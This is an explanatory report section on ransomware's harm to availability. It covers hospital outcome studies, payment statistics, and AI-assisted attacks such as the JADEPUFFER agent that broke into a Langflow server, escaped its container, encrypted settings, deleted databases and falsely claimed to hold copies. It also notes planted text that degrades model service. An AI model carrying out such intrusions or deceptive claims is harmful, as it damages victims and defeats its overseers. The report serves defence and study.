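Paying the ransom does not restore service immediately. The victim still has to unlock the files, check that they work, and find out how the intruder got in. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* that organisations under pressure to resume work sometimes restore their systems before removing the attacker. In the Semperis survey Pogorelec describes, 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year.

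### Double extortion

In double extortion, the attacker also steals a copy of the files, so the victim loses confidentiality as well as availability. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 65% of incidents involved data theft. The trade publication MSSP Alert describes a survey in which 60% of victims had a data breach but 85% received threats to publish or resell their data. Either some gangs threatened to publish data they had not stolen, or the 85% refers only to victims who had lost data.

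A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it by unlocking a file, but nobody can prove that a criminal paid to delete a stolen database has deleted every copy. In Proofpoint's survey, 37% of the organisations that paid faced a second demand.

Some gangs now add personal threats. According to Pogorelec, attackers threatened employees' family or friends at 37% of the organisations surveyed, and 23% reported swatting, a false emergency call made to send police to someone's home.

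### From locked files to public harm

In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide used ransomware to encrypt business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company itself shut down the pipeline to keep the ransomware from reaching the systems that controlled the fuel. The pipeline stayed closed for five days, and petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half of it.

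An operator can therefore lose a physical service because it does not know which systems an attacker has reached. Better separation between the office network and the control systems might have let Colonial Pipeline keep pumping.

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare harmed hospitals that had not been attacked themselves but depended on the company's services. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, processed about 15 billion healthcare transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the attackers used stolen credentials to enter a system without multi-factor authentication and began encrypting systems nine days later. When the company disconnected its systems, pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance and hospitals could not collect payments. In an American Hospital Association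 survey that March, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but a second group then claimed to have the stolen data and made its own demand. The breach exposed information about roughly 190 million people.

In September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. These airports also relied on a shared supplier, but their staff checked passengers in by hand. Manual check-in was slow, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Aircraft kept flying because staff knew how to do the work without the software.

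### What happened at attacked hospitals

These cases show how ransomware can cause harm, but not how much it causes on average. The strongest evidence on that comes from McGlave and colleagues, who used breach reports to the government, a security company's records and news coverage to compile a database of 374 ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

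A simple comparison of the weeks before and after an attack could mistake a holiday or a wave of Covid-19 for an effect of ransomware. The researchers therefore used unaffected hospitals to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = change at attacked hospitals − change at unaffected hospitals

Suppose weekly admissions fall from 100 to 78 at an attacked hospital and from 100 to 98 at the comparison hospitals. The estimated effect is the difference, a fall of 20 admissions a week. The comparison hospitals were in the same state but not in the same local market, because an attacked hospital's neighbours might receive its patients.

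During the first week of an attack, the researchers found these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Emergency, inpatient and outpatient visits | Down 17% to 25% |
| Medicare revenue | Down 19% to 41% |
| Emergency patients arriving by ambulance | Down 26% |
| Revenue from outpatient imaging | Down 44% |

Revenue fell further than the number of patients, probably because hospitals treated people without some of the usual services. A hospital cannot bill for a scan if its imaging system is down. Only unplanned admissions fell, which fits with hospitals sending ambulances elsewhere.

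Patient numbers returned to normal within two to three weeks. The researchers estimate that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of its annual revenue, not counting the costs of investigation and lawsuits.

### Deaths in hospital

The researchers measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Comparisons of later admissions could be distorted, because a hospital in trouble may turn away the sickest new patients.

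In the working paper, the attack raised these patients' risk of dying in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%. This result was only marginally significant. If attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. When the researchers instead used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, they found an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or 36%.

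The final version (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, gives larger and more consistent figures. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports an increase of 34% to 38%.

The working paper also found larger effects in some groups. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 36% to 55%. Among Black patients they rose by 62% to 73%. Staff accounts suggest how such harm could happen. During an attack on the CommonSpirit hospital chain in 2022, emergency nurses in Washington state reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for.

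The absolute number of deaths is small. SecureWorld (2024) reports an earlier estimate from this research of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or about one for every two to four attacked hospitals. The full toll is probably higher because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance.

The comparison is convincing for the fall in patient numbers, which was large and immediate. Visits, revenue and death rates had been stable in the weeks before the attacks, and no hospital characteristic consistently predicted when an attack would come. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The researchers found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which is puzzling if attacks killed many patients who would otherwise have lived. Some of the patients who died may already have been close to death, or the 30-day figures may vary too much to reveal a modest increase.

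The sample also has limits. It covers mainly older patients, ends in 2021 and omits unreported attacks. Many of the attacks happened during the pandemic. News coverage is an imperfect guide to severity, since journalists may investigate a hospital more closely if patients have died there.

The hospital figures are best treated as a rough upper limit on the harm from losing an AI system. Attacked hospitals could lose records, imaging and drug-dispensing systems at once. A hospital that lost only an AI program for reading scans would still have the scanner, the records and its radiologists. The harm would be closer to the hospital figures if the hospital relied on the program and no longer had enough radiologists to do its work.

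### Neighbouring hospitals

McGlave and colleagues repeated their analysis for whole hospital markets and found that the total number of emergency visits did not change, because nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the patients displaced by an attack. Attacks hit about 4% of US hospitals in the six years of the study but affected a quarter of hospital markets.

The researchers found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but the extra patients can still strain them. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a nearby health system was under attack. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and more than twice as many patients left without seeing a doctor.

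That study had no comparison group, and it covered an extreme case: two departments next to a large system that was attacked. Its results are consistent with the national ones, because longer waits are common and deaths are rare. Spare capacity nearby seems to have limited the harm. If one attack disabled every hospital in a city, or a supplier they all used, displaced patients would have no working hospital nearby.

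### Counting attacks and payments

Nobody has a complete count of ransomware attacks. Many published totals come from the gangs' own websites, where they name victims to pressure them. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks this way between July and September 2026, or about 29 a day. This was the highest quarterly total so far.

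Gangs can lie about their victims, and victims who pay quickly may never appear on the gangs' leak sites. If 40% of victims paid in secret and the rest were all listed, 2,627 claims would mean almost 4,400 attacks.

Estimates of growth differ widely. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), an article on a report by the security company Malwarebytes, gives an 8% rise in attacks for 2025. Security Magazine's *New Research* (2026) reports a 389% increase in victims. These figures are too far apart to be measurements of the same thing, even allowing for different definitions. A company that starts to monitor more websites will find more victims even if attacks do not increase. IBM counted 49% more active ransomware and extortion groups, but it attributes the rise to larger groups breaking up, so the number of attacks may not have risen by 49%.

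Estimates of how many victims pay also vary. Semperis and Proofpoint survey security staff, while Coveware, which negotiates with attackers, reports on its own clients. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates the total amount criminals receive.

| Collector | Latest figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 59% paid (2026) | Covers only organisations that had already suffered a successful attack |
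| Proofpoint | 54% paid (2026) | Relies on what staff know and will admit |
| Coveware | 23% paid (third quarter of 2025) | Leaves out victims who hire no negotiator or use another one |
| Chainalysis | About $814 million paid in 2024 | Misses payments to wallets it has not linked to criminals |

The surveys and Coveware may disagree partly because they count different things. Coveware counts cases, while Semperis asks whether an organisation paid, and most of its respondents had suffered several attacks. If an organisation pays 23% of the time and suffers three attacks, its chance of paying at least once is 1 − 0.77³, or 54%. Victims who hire a negotiator may also be better prepared to refuse.

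The decline in ransom payments is clearer than their level. Semperis found that the share paying a ransom fell from 78% in its 2024 report to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Chainalysis' original estimate of total payments for 2024 was about a third lower than its total for 2023. Attacks are still expensive for victims who refuse to pay. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, up 11% in a year.

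Almost all of these collectors sell security services. Their figures are useful for following a trend within one company's data, but much less useful for comparing one company's data with another's.

### How much of the work AI does

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known ransomware powered by AI. Engineers at New York University then explained that it was their research prototype, which they had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service during testing. The program used an openly available language model to write small scripts as it ran, including scripts to find valuable files and encrypt them. The scripts changed from run to run, which makes them harder for antivirus software to recognise. PromptLock had no victims, but it showed that the method was feasible.

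*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes a case from September 2026 in which an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang broke into a UK school network and set up connections that let accounts on one school's network log in to others. Investigators at the security company Bitdefender concluded that a human ran parts of the attack and that an AI agent probably ran others.

Their main evidence is timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, as if someone was reading the results and deciding what to do. The attacker also made a mistake with the schools' backup software that is typical of a model relying on its training instead of the manual.

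This is reasonable evidence, but it rests on nine retries, and a person with prepared scripts might work at a similar pace. Baciu is cautious about it because the investigators had no access to the attacker's machine, so they could not identify a model or rule out a person copying text to and from a chatbot. The attacker's methods were not new, and if an agent took part, it mainly saved the attacker some tedious troubleshooting.

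Much larger claims have reached the public. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) took its headline from the Semperis survey, but the article opens by reporting that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The two measures differ if most victims suffered several attacks, since one attack involving AI would be enough to count a victim.

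Semperis' own summary describes the 84% as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", which could cover anything from an agent running the whole intrusion to a chatbot proofreading an email. The summary also gives narrower figures. It says 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and 44% had their own AI agents or systems exploited. These add up to exactly 84%, which may be a coincidence. But if Semperis combined the two answers, AI was a target or a way in for more than half of the "AI-linked" cases, and not necessarily a tool the criminals brought with them.

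Victims also have little way of knowing whether an attacker used AI. Bitdefender's specialists examined the timing of individual commands and still called their view an interpretation. A well-written phishing email sent to an office worker contains no reliable sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it. The 84% figure is therefore better evidence of what security staff believe than of how criminals work. The same problem affects Proofpoint's finding that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI made the attack more effective.

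Even the companies that publish such figures describe AI's role more modestly. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, told Greenberg that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks* reports a similar conclusion from Securin, another security company. Malwarebytes found that hands-on intrusions by people still dominated in 2025.

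That may have begun to change in October 2026. Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported sharp increases in breaches that month, many between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Experts blamed publicly available AI agents that can carry out long operations almost alone. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October, and Rapid7 said its total had risen by 41% while the number of severe incidents stayed level. The figures also cover breaches of all kinds, not just ransomware. More accessible tools may be producing more attempts and minor break-ins without yet causing a similar rise in disasters.

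### Whether to ban payments

In July 2025, the UK government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban would cover hospitals, councils and schools like those in the 3AM case. North Carolina and Florida had already passed narrower laws for public bodies.

Supporters argue that ransomware exists because it is profitable, and that each payment raises the risk for everyone else, as in the "extortionality" model. Paying may not help the victim, either. Semperis (2025) found that nearly 20% of companies that paid got unusable decryption keys or had their data published anyway. Its chief executive, Mickey Bresman, calls a payment "a downpayment on the next attack", though he accepts that some victims have no choice.

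Opponents of a ban on ransom payments point to the victims it could harm. A hospital that cannot restore its records may put patients at risk if it refuses to pay, and a small company may go bankrupt. Some victims would pay secretly, which would leave the police with less information and let criminals threaten to reveal the illegal payment. Gangs could also attack organisations that the ban does not cover, or sell stolen data.

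The dispute over banning ransom payments depends partly on whether paying gets a critical service running sooner, and there is little evidence on that. McGlave and colleagues did not compare hospitals that paid with hospitals that refused. Colonial Pipeline paid within a day or so, but its pipeline was still closed for most of a week. In October 2026, a US company agreed to pay and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." A ban would do patients little harm if payment saves little time, but if payment saves a week, the hospital study suggests that a strict ban could lead to more deaths in the short term, even if it prevented attacks later.

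To work, a ban on ransom payments would also have to convince attackers that they won't be paid. Many of them break in wherever they find an opening and learn who the victim is afterwards, so they would probably keep attacking public bodies for some time after those bodies stopped paying. Meanwhile, the victims would depend on backups and outside specialists. A government that forbids a hospital to pay would need to guarantee it that help, but specialists can be in short supply. On one day in October 2026, the security firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away in the first half of the year.

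## Case reports: ransomware and extortion aimed at AI systems

In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported a ransomware program, ENCFORGE, whose target list included AI model files as well as the ordinary business documents and databases that most ransomware locks. An AI agent tried to run ENCFORGE on a server that the same attacker, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, had already used to extort the owner of a database.

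### An agent extorts a database

The server ran Langflow, open-source software for building applications on language models. Langflow servers often hold the passwords and access keys that these applications need for other services. This server had a flaw that let anyone on the internet run programs on it without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were using.

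*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent first explored the Langflow server. It collected keys for AI services, cloud passwords and database logins, and copied Langflow's own database. It then tried default passwords on nearby systems, and one worked on a file store, which gave it access to backups, machine-learning files and more credentials. The agent also made the server contact the attacker every 30 minutes.

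The agent's main target was a separate production server with a database and Nacos, a program that stores the settings other software needs to run. The agent already had the database administrator's password, and Sysdig doesn't know where it came from. The agent encrypted all 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

Paying would not have helped the victim. The agent generated a random key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it to the attacker. The key might survive if the attacker logged everything the agent displayed, but the victim could not rely on this. The chance of successful decryption in the ransom calculation was therefore close to zero, so any ransom was too high. The agent wrote in its code that it had already copied the deleted databases to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence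 of a copy.

The note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. The agent may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a payment would have gone to a stranger, or the attacker may control the wallet. Clark could not determine which explanation was right.

### How much the agent did by itself

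Sysdig called this the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish. The evidence that a model wrote and sent the commands is strong. The agent issued more than 600 distinct programs in a short time, many with comments explaining why it had chosen a target. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once.

The agent also corrected its mistakes quickly. Twelve seconds after a login failed, it tested two possible causes, and 19 seconds later it sent a 15-line program that fixed the problem. These intervals are shorter than those in the 3AM attack on UK schools. Each correction also fitted the particular error, and a person using prepared scripts would have had to anticipate those errors.

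The best evidence comes from a trap that Sysdig set on the server. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark explained that Sysdig had hidden the locations of files or services in ordinary paragraphs, sometimes in rare languages. An ordinary scanning program could not have extracted them because they did not follow a fixed pattern. The attacker went to those locations, so something had read and understood the text. A human could have done that too, but hardly at the speed of the rest of the attack.

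None of this shows that the agent acted without a human. Clark said on the podcast that "there's always a human behind it". According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, he clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. The agent carried out the attack from there. Kumar (2026) is more cautious in *JADEPUFFER*, writing that an agent "appears to have performed many tactical intrusion steps" after the initial break-in. Outsiders have little to check this against because most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig, as WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* acknowledges.

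Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks the person behind the attack was an amateur. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, he points to the lost key and the apparent lack of a real payment address. He also warns that blaming the AI distracts from the criminal who directs it. His view is compatible with Clark's main worry, that agents let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to require expertise. An amateur can be worse for the victim than a professional gang, which has a reason to keep its keys.

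Analysts disagree about how much time defenders have to respond. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security told ITPro that the gap between the first warning and serious damage is now "measured in seconds, not hours". Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, quoted in Muncaster (2026), *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, described an agent doing several hours' work in minutes. The timings in this case are closer to Renfrow's description. Crystal Morin of Sysdig said on the podcast that the extortion stage took about 30 minutes. The agent also tried many things that failed, and each failure gave someone a chance to notice it.

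### ENCFORGE: ransomware with model files on its list

The attacker returned to the same Langflow server after Sysdig published its first report. The attack again began with the known flaw and a search for passwords, but this time the agent tried to encrypt files across the whole machine, as Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves*.

Langflow was running in a container, which is supposed to isolate an application from the rest of the machine. But the owner had left the container with access to the system that creates and controls containers. The agent used this access to create a new container with full control of the machine. In less than five and a half minutes, it wrote and revised scripts until one seemed to work. The final script was meant to copy ENCFORGE onto the machine, do a trial scan, start the real encryption and count the locked files.

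ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types. It uses the combination of symmetric and public-key encryption common in ransomware, but encrypts only some regions of each file, which saves a lot of time with models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At a gigabyte per second, encrypting all of it would take over two minutes. Encrypting a tenth would take 14 seconds and would normally still make the model unusable.

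In the ransom note, the attacker threatened to delete the key after seven days. ENCFORGE's built-in public key implies that the attacker kept the matching private key, so a victim might have been able to recover their files by paying the ransom, unlike in the first attack.

Clark argues that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems and is not a general-purpose program. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The program's help text gives, as examples of file types to add to its target list, two more kinds of model file, which must have been a deliberate choice. But Clark counts only 22 AI-related types on the list, about 12% of the total, including model weights, checkpoints, training data and search indexes. On the podcast he put the number at 20 to 30. ENCFORGE also contains code to close Word and Outlook on Windows computers and delete Windows' recovery copies. It looks like ordinary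 ransomware whose author deliberately added AI files to its targets.

The two reports support some conclusions about ENCFORGE much better than others:

| Conclusion | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker meant to lock AI files | The list of file types and the help text | Strong |
| The same attacker carried out both operations | The same contact email and internet address | Strong |
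| The agent tried to start the real encryption | The final script | Strong |
| The attacker stole no files in this session | ENCFORGE cannot send data, and Sysdig saw no other copying | Fairly strong, though the agent did collect passwords |
| The attacker was running a wider campaign | Labels that seem to number this machine among others | Weak |
| ENCFORGE locked valuable files | None published | Unknown |

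The Hacker News (2026) points out that Sysdig did not publish the number of locked files, name the organisation or report any other victims. It asked Sysdig about the scale of the campaign but had received no reply by publication.

Sysdig's account also has a gap. The agent's attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, but the final script copied the program from the folder where that download should have put it. Clark does not explain how the program got there. Unless a later download succeeded, the encryption never started.

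### The server was probably a decoy

Several details suggest that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a decoy made to look like a neglected server so that security researchers can watch what attackers do, though neither of Sysdig's reports calls it one. Sysdig had planted text on it to identify AI agents, and the text worked in sessions weeks apart. The first report describes one stolen file as written "inside the jail" and "logged as a captured artifact", which is how researchers talk about a decoy. The server still had the same flaw after Sysdig published an account of the break-in. Clark also said on the podcast that there were no models on it.

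If the server was a decoy, Sysdig watched a real attacker try to destroy AI models, but no organisation lost any. The number of locked files would then be a poor measure of the harm ENCFORGE can do, because Sysdig would have chosen which files to put on the server. The case would still be good evidence of what the attacker wanted.

The database in the first attack seems to have been real. Clark calls it a third party's server, and Sysdig describes it as a production system. But Sysdig reconstructed the damage from what it captured on the Langflow server, and does not say that it examined the database afterwards.

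### What it costs to lose a model

Clark writes that encrypted AI models "cannot be restored after they are wiped". This is wrong if the owner has a copy, because a model's weights are ordinary files. Later in the same report, he accepts that a backup would return the organisation to the state of the last clean copy. The loss is then:

loss = harm from downtime + cost of redoing work since the last clean copy + cost of replacing data that has no copy

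An old backup is also less of a problem for a finished model than for a customer database that changes every day, because the weights of a released model stay the same until the developer replaces them. But if the model is still in training, the developer loses all the training done since the last backup.

Suppose a company spends $300,000 over 12 weeks adapting a public model to its own data, at a steady $25,000 a week. If ransomware then locks its files, the cost of redoing the work depends on what survives:

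| What survives | Cost of redoing the work |
|---|---|
| A copy of the finished model | Nothing |
| A week-old copy of a model still in training | $25,000 |
| The training data and code, but no copy of the adapted model | Up to $300,000 |
| None of the company's own files | Up to $300,000, plus the cost of replacing the data |

In the last two cases, the company can still download the original public model and may be able to run a basic service on it while repeating the adaptation.

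Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a "representative" model that a business has fine-tuned would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The estimate combines cloud GPU prices for several training runs with the wages of the engineers who manage those runs. Clark notes that the hardware for a single run costs relatively little and that repeated experiments and labour account for most of the total. He does not give the model's size, the number of runs or the hours of work, so others cannot reproduce the calculation.

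The true cost could be lower for a company that kept good records. Much of the original expense goes on finding out which data and settings work, and a company that still has those settings can repeat the successful run without the failed ones. Clark also warns that one attack could lock several models on shared storage, and the company would have to pay to rebuild each one. But models that use the same data and code should cost less to rebuild together than separately.

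On the podcast, Clark called $500,000 a "very safe estimate" of the cost for a medium-sized model and said a bigger company could lose a lot more. A developer in the middle of a large training run may have spent many times $500,000 since its last safe copy.

Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it benefits if customers believe that models are expensive and hard to replace. But its estimate is not unusually high for ransomware. The average recovery cost in Sophos' survey is more than three times the top of Sysdig's range, and for many companies a lost model would be only part of the total cost.

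Storing a backup costs very little by comparison. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, a copy of a 140-gigabyte model costs less than $3 a month. Checkpoints from an unfinished training run are harder to protect, because they also contain the training program's working data and can be several times larger than the finished weights. A team that saves a checkpoint every hour may keep only the latest few, all on the storage that the training machines use, so an attacker who reaches that storage could lock every copy.

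### CyrusOne: extortion by theft

A good backup protects against ENCFORGE's threat, but not against a threat to publish stolen data. In August 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from CyrusOne, which runs data centres used by Microsoft and Meta. TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reports that the group claimed to have 12.9 million customer-management records and 600 gigabytes of internal documents, including contracts and building diagrams.

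The group later published data that it said came from the company. According to Have I Been Pwned's *CyrusOne Data Breach*, an entry in a public database of leaks, the data included 373,000 different email addresses and was largely business contact details such as names, phone numbers and job titles. It also included support tickets and other information about the company's operations. The published personal data was less sensitive than the group's claims might suggest. The figure of 12.9 million records is consistent with 373,000 addresses, since one customer can appear in many records.

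Neither account mentions encrypted files or a data centre going offline. The demand was nearly 19 times the median in Sophos' survey, so attackers evidently think they can ask for a lot without interrupting a service. But demands can be negotiated down, and the decision to publish suggests that CyrusOne did not pay this one.

The theft could still contribute to a later loss of availability. TechRadar notes that the stolen information could help someone break into the buildings. A floor plan would also help an intruder find the power supply or the network cables. There is no report that anyone has used the data this way.

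### Hijacked AI clusters

Attackers can also take over AI computers for their own use. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its developers designed it for private networks and did not originally require a login, but some users connected it directly to the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for months, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. In November 2025, it reported a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to search for more victims.

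Cryptocurrency miners want the machines to keep running, so they have a reason to take only part of the capacity. In the second campaign, the attackers limited themselves to about 60% of the available processing power to avoid notice. A ten-day training run that needs the whole cluster would take 25 days on the remaining 40%. The owner may blame the slowdown on bad code or a faulty machine. The attackers reduce availability even though they have no interest in doing so.

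The second campaign also included tools for denial-of-service attacks, so one company's AI cluster could help take another company's website offline. An attacker who can run programs on a cluster could just as easily encrypt its files. Clark said that the JADEPUFFER agent also looked for Ray. These attackers may have preferred mining to ransomware because they could make money without negotiating with a victim.

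### Protecting and rebuilding model artefacts

An organisation needs at least one copy of its important model artefacts that an intruder on its main network cannot change. An offline copy is kept on a disk or tape that is disconnected except during backups. An immutable copy stays online, but the storage system prevents anyone, including administrators, from altering or deleting it until a set date. Clark recommends either kind for production models.

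The backup copy must not depend on passwords that the attacker could find on the main system. In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the file store that accepted a default password contained backups. If those had been a company's only copies, the agent could have deleted them along with the originals.

The right interval between copies depends on how fast the work accumulates. If a training run costs $2,000 an hour and the team makes a protected copy once a day, an attack at a random moment destroys 12 hours of work on average, worth $24,000. Copying every four hours reduces the average loss to $4,000. But the team then has to store six times as many copies, and if those copies are immutable, it can't delete them early to free up space. A reasonable compromise is to keep frequent checkpoints on fast storage and send only some of them to protected storage.

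Training data needs a backup stored separately from the model weights. If both are on one disk, an attack can destroy the model and the means of rebuilding it. A company can rebuild a search index from the original documents, so backing up the documents is a higher priority than backing up the index.

Clark also recommends restricting which accounts can reach the weights. A program that answers users' questions needs to read the weights but never to change them. However, the agent had given itself full control of the machine, so these restrictions would not have protected any weights stored there from ENCFORGE. They work better when the weights are on a separate storage system that enforces the restrictions itself.

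A restored model may not be safe to use, because an intruder might have tampered with the backup or altered the weights before anyone noticed the attack. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, which changes if even one weight changes. The owner records the hash when the model is approved, stores it where the attacker cannot edit it, and compares it with the hash of the restored file.

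A matching fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed since the owner recorded the fingerprint. If an attacker poisoned the model during training, the fingerprint will match the poisoned version. The owner should also run the restored model on test questions, though these could miss a hidden trigger. Some older model formats can contain programs that run when someone opens the file, so the owner should run the first test on an isolated machine.

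Patching would have stopped both JADEPUFFER attacks at the start. Clark advises updating Langflow to version 1.3.0 or later, which fixes the flaw the agent used. But The Hacker News notes that attackers have since exploited two other flaws, which Langflow's developers fixed in versions 1.9.0 and 1.9.1, so a server still running 1.3.0 is exposed to both. The owner of a server that has been vulnerable also needs to replace every password and key stored on it, because an update doesn't invalidate those an attacker has already taken.

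Few AI development tools need to be open to the whole internet. A company can put Langflow or Ray behind a login on a private network and prevent applications from creating new containers. Sysdig also suggests an alarm for large numbers of files ending in ".locked", the extension ENCFORGE adds to every file it encrypts. But an attacker can easily change the extension, and this alarm sounds only after encryption has begun. An alarm for when Langflow tries to create a container is more useful, because Langflow has no normal reason to do so and the attempt comes before the encryption.

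Finally, a company should practise rebuilding, to find out whether it can get enough GPUs at short notice and whether it has saved everything it needs, including the training code, the settings, the exact versions of other software and the tests for the finished model. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes, but copying 10 terabytes of training data takes 22 hours. Training involves some randomness, so a model rebuilt from the same data will probably behave a little differently from the original, and the company has to allow time to test it before customers rely on it.

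## Expert assessments: availability compared with theft and tampering

A company with a protected copy of its model can recover from ransomware such as ENCFORGE, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model. Protecting availability can therefore weaken confidentiality. Measures that protect against tampering can also make a system less available. Which protection should come first depends on which loss would do the most harm, and experts disagree about that.

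### What standards and laws cover

The NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats availability, integrity and privacy as separate goals and does not rank them. NIST (2025) describes several ways that text planted in a web page or document can make a generative AI system less available. The text can make the model do a slow task before it answers, forbid it from using a tool such as search, or make it format its output so that other software cannot read it. In a presentation on trustworthy AI, Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, argued that organisations cannot maximise every desirable attribute of a system at once, so they have to choose priorities for each use.

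OWASP's list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which groups denial of service, denial of wallet and copying a model through its answers because all three depend on an application that lets people use the model too much. Limits on use can help against all of them. But an attacker who wants to slow a service needs to use a lot of its computing power at once, while someone copying a model needs the service to keep working and can spread the requests over weeks.

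The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers availability partly under "robustness". Under Article 15, developers can make high-risk systems, such as software that helps run a water supply or dispatch ambulances, robust through technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. The article also requires protection against attackers and lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but not denial of service. A sponge example that slows a model but leaves its answer correct would fit none of the listed attacks, though it might fall under the article's general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's performance.

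The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. On a strict reading, the disruption category would exclude most outages, because service eventually returns. An outage that led to a patient's death would still count, even if the AI system caused the death only indirectly.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. The Act's list of critical safety incidents has no equivalent entry for making a model unavailable.

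### What AI companies protect

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks for managing the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of these and describes them as approaches to managing catastrophic risks, which do not include a chatbot outage lasting an afternoon.

The framework that OpenAI published to meet the Californian and European rules covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Cyber offence would include a criminal using an OpenAI model to disable a hospital's network, but none of the four categories would include a criminal disabling ChatGPT itself.

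*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), an influential report from the research organisation RAND, has a similar focus. Its subtitle gives its aim as preventing theft and misuse. The report describes 38 ways to attack the security of weights and sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a shorter guide published later in 2024, kept the same focus.

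These omissions don't show that AI companies neglect availability. A company loses money and customers when its service fails, so it has a commercial reason to prevent outages. It has less reason to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people, such as the misuse of a stolen model, and safety frameworks are partly meant to correct this. But outages can also harm people other than the provider's customers. If a hospital's AI system fails, the provider may owe the hospital a refund, but the most serious harm is to the patients.

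### How practitioners rank the risks

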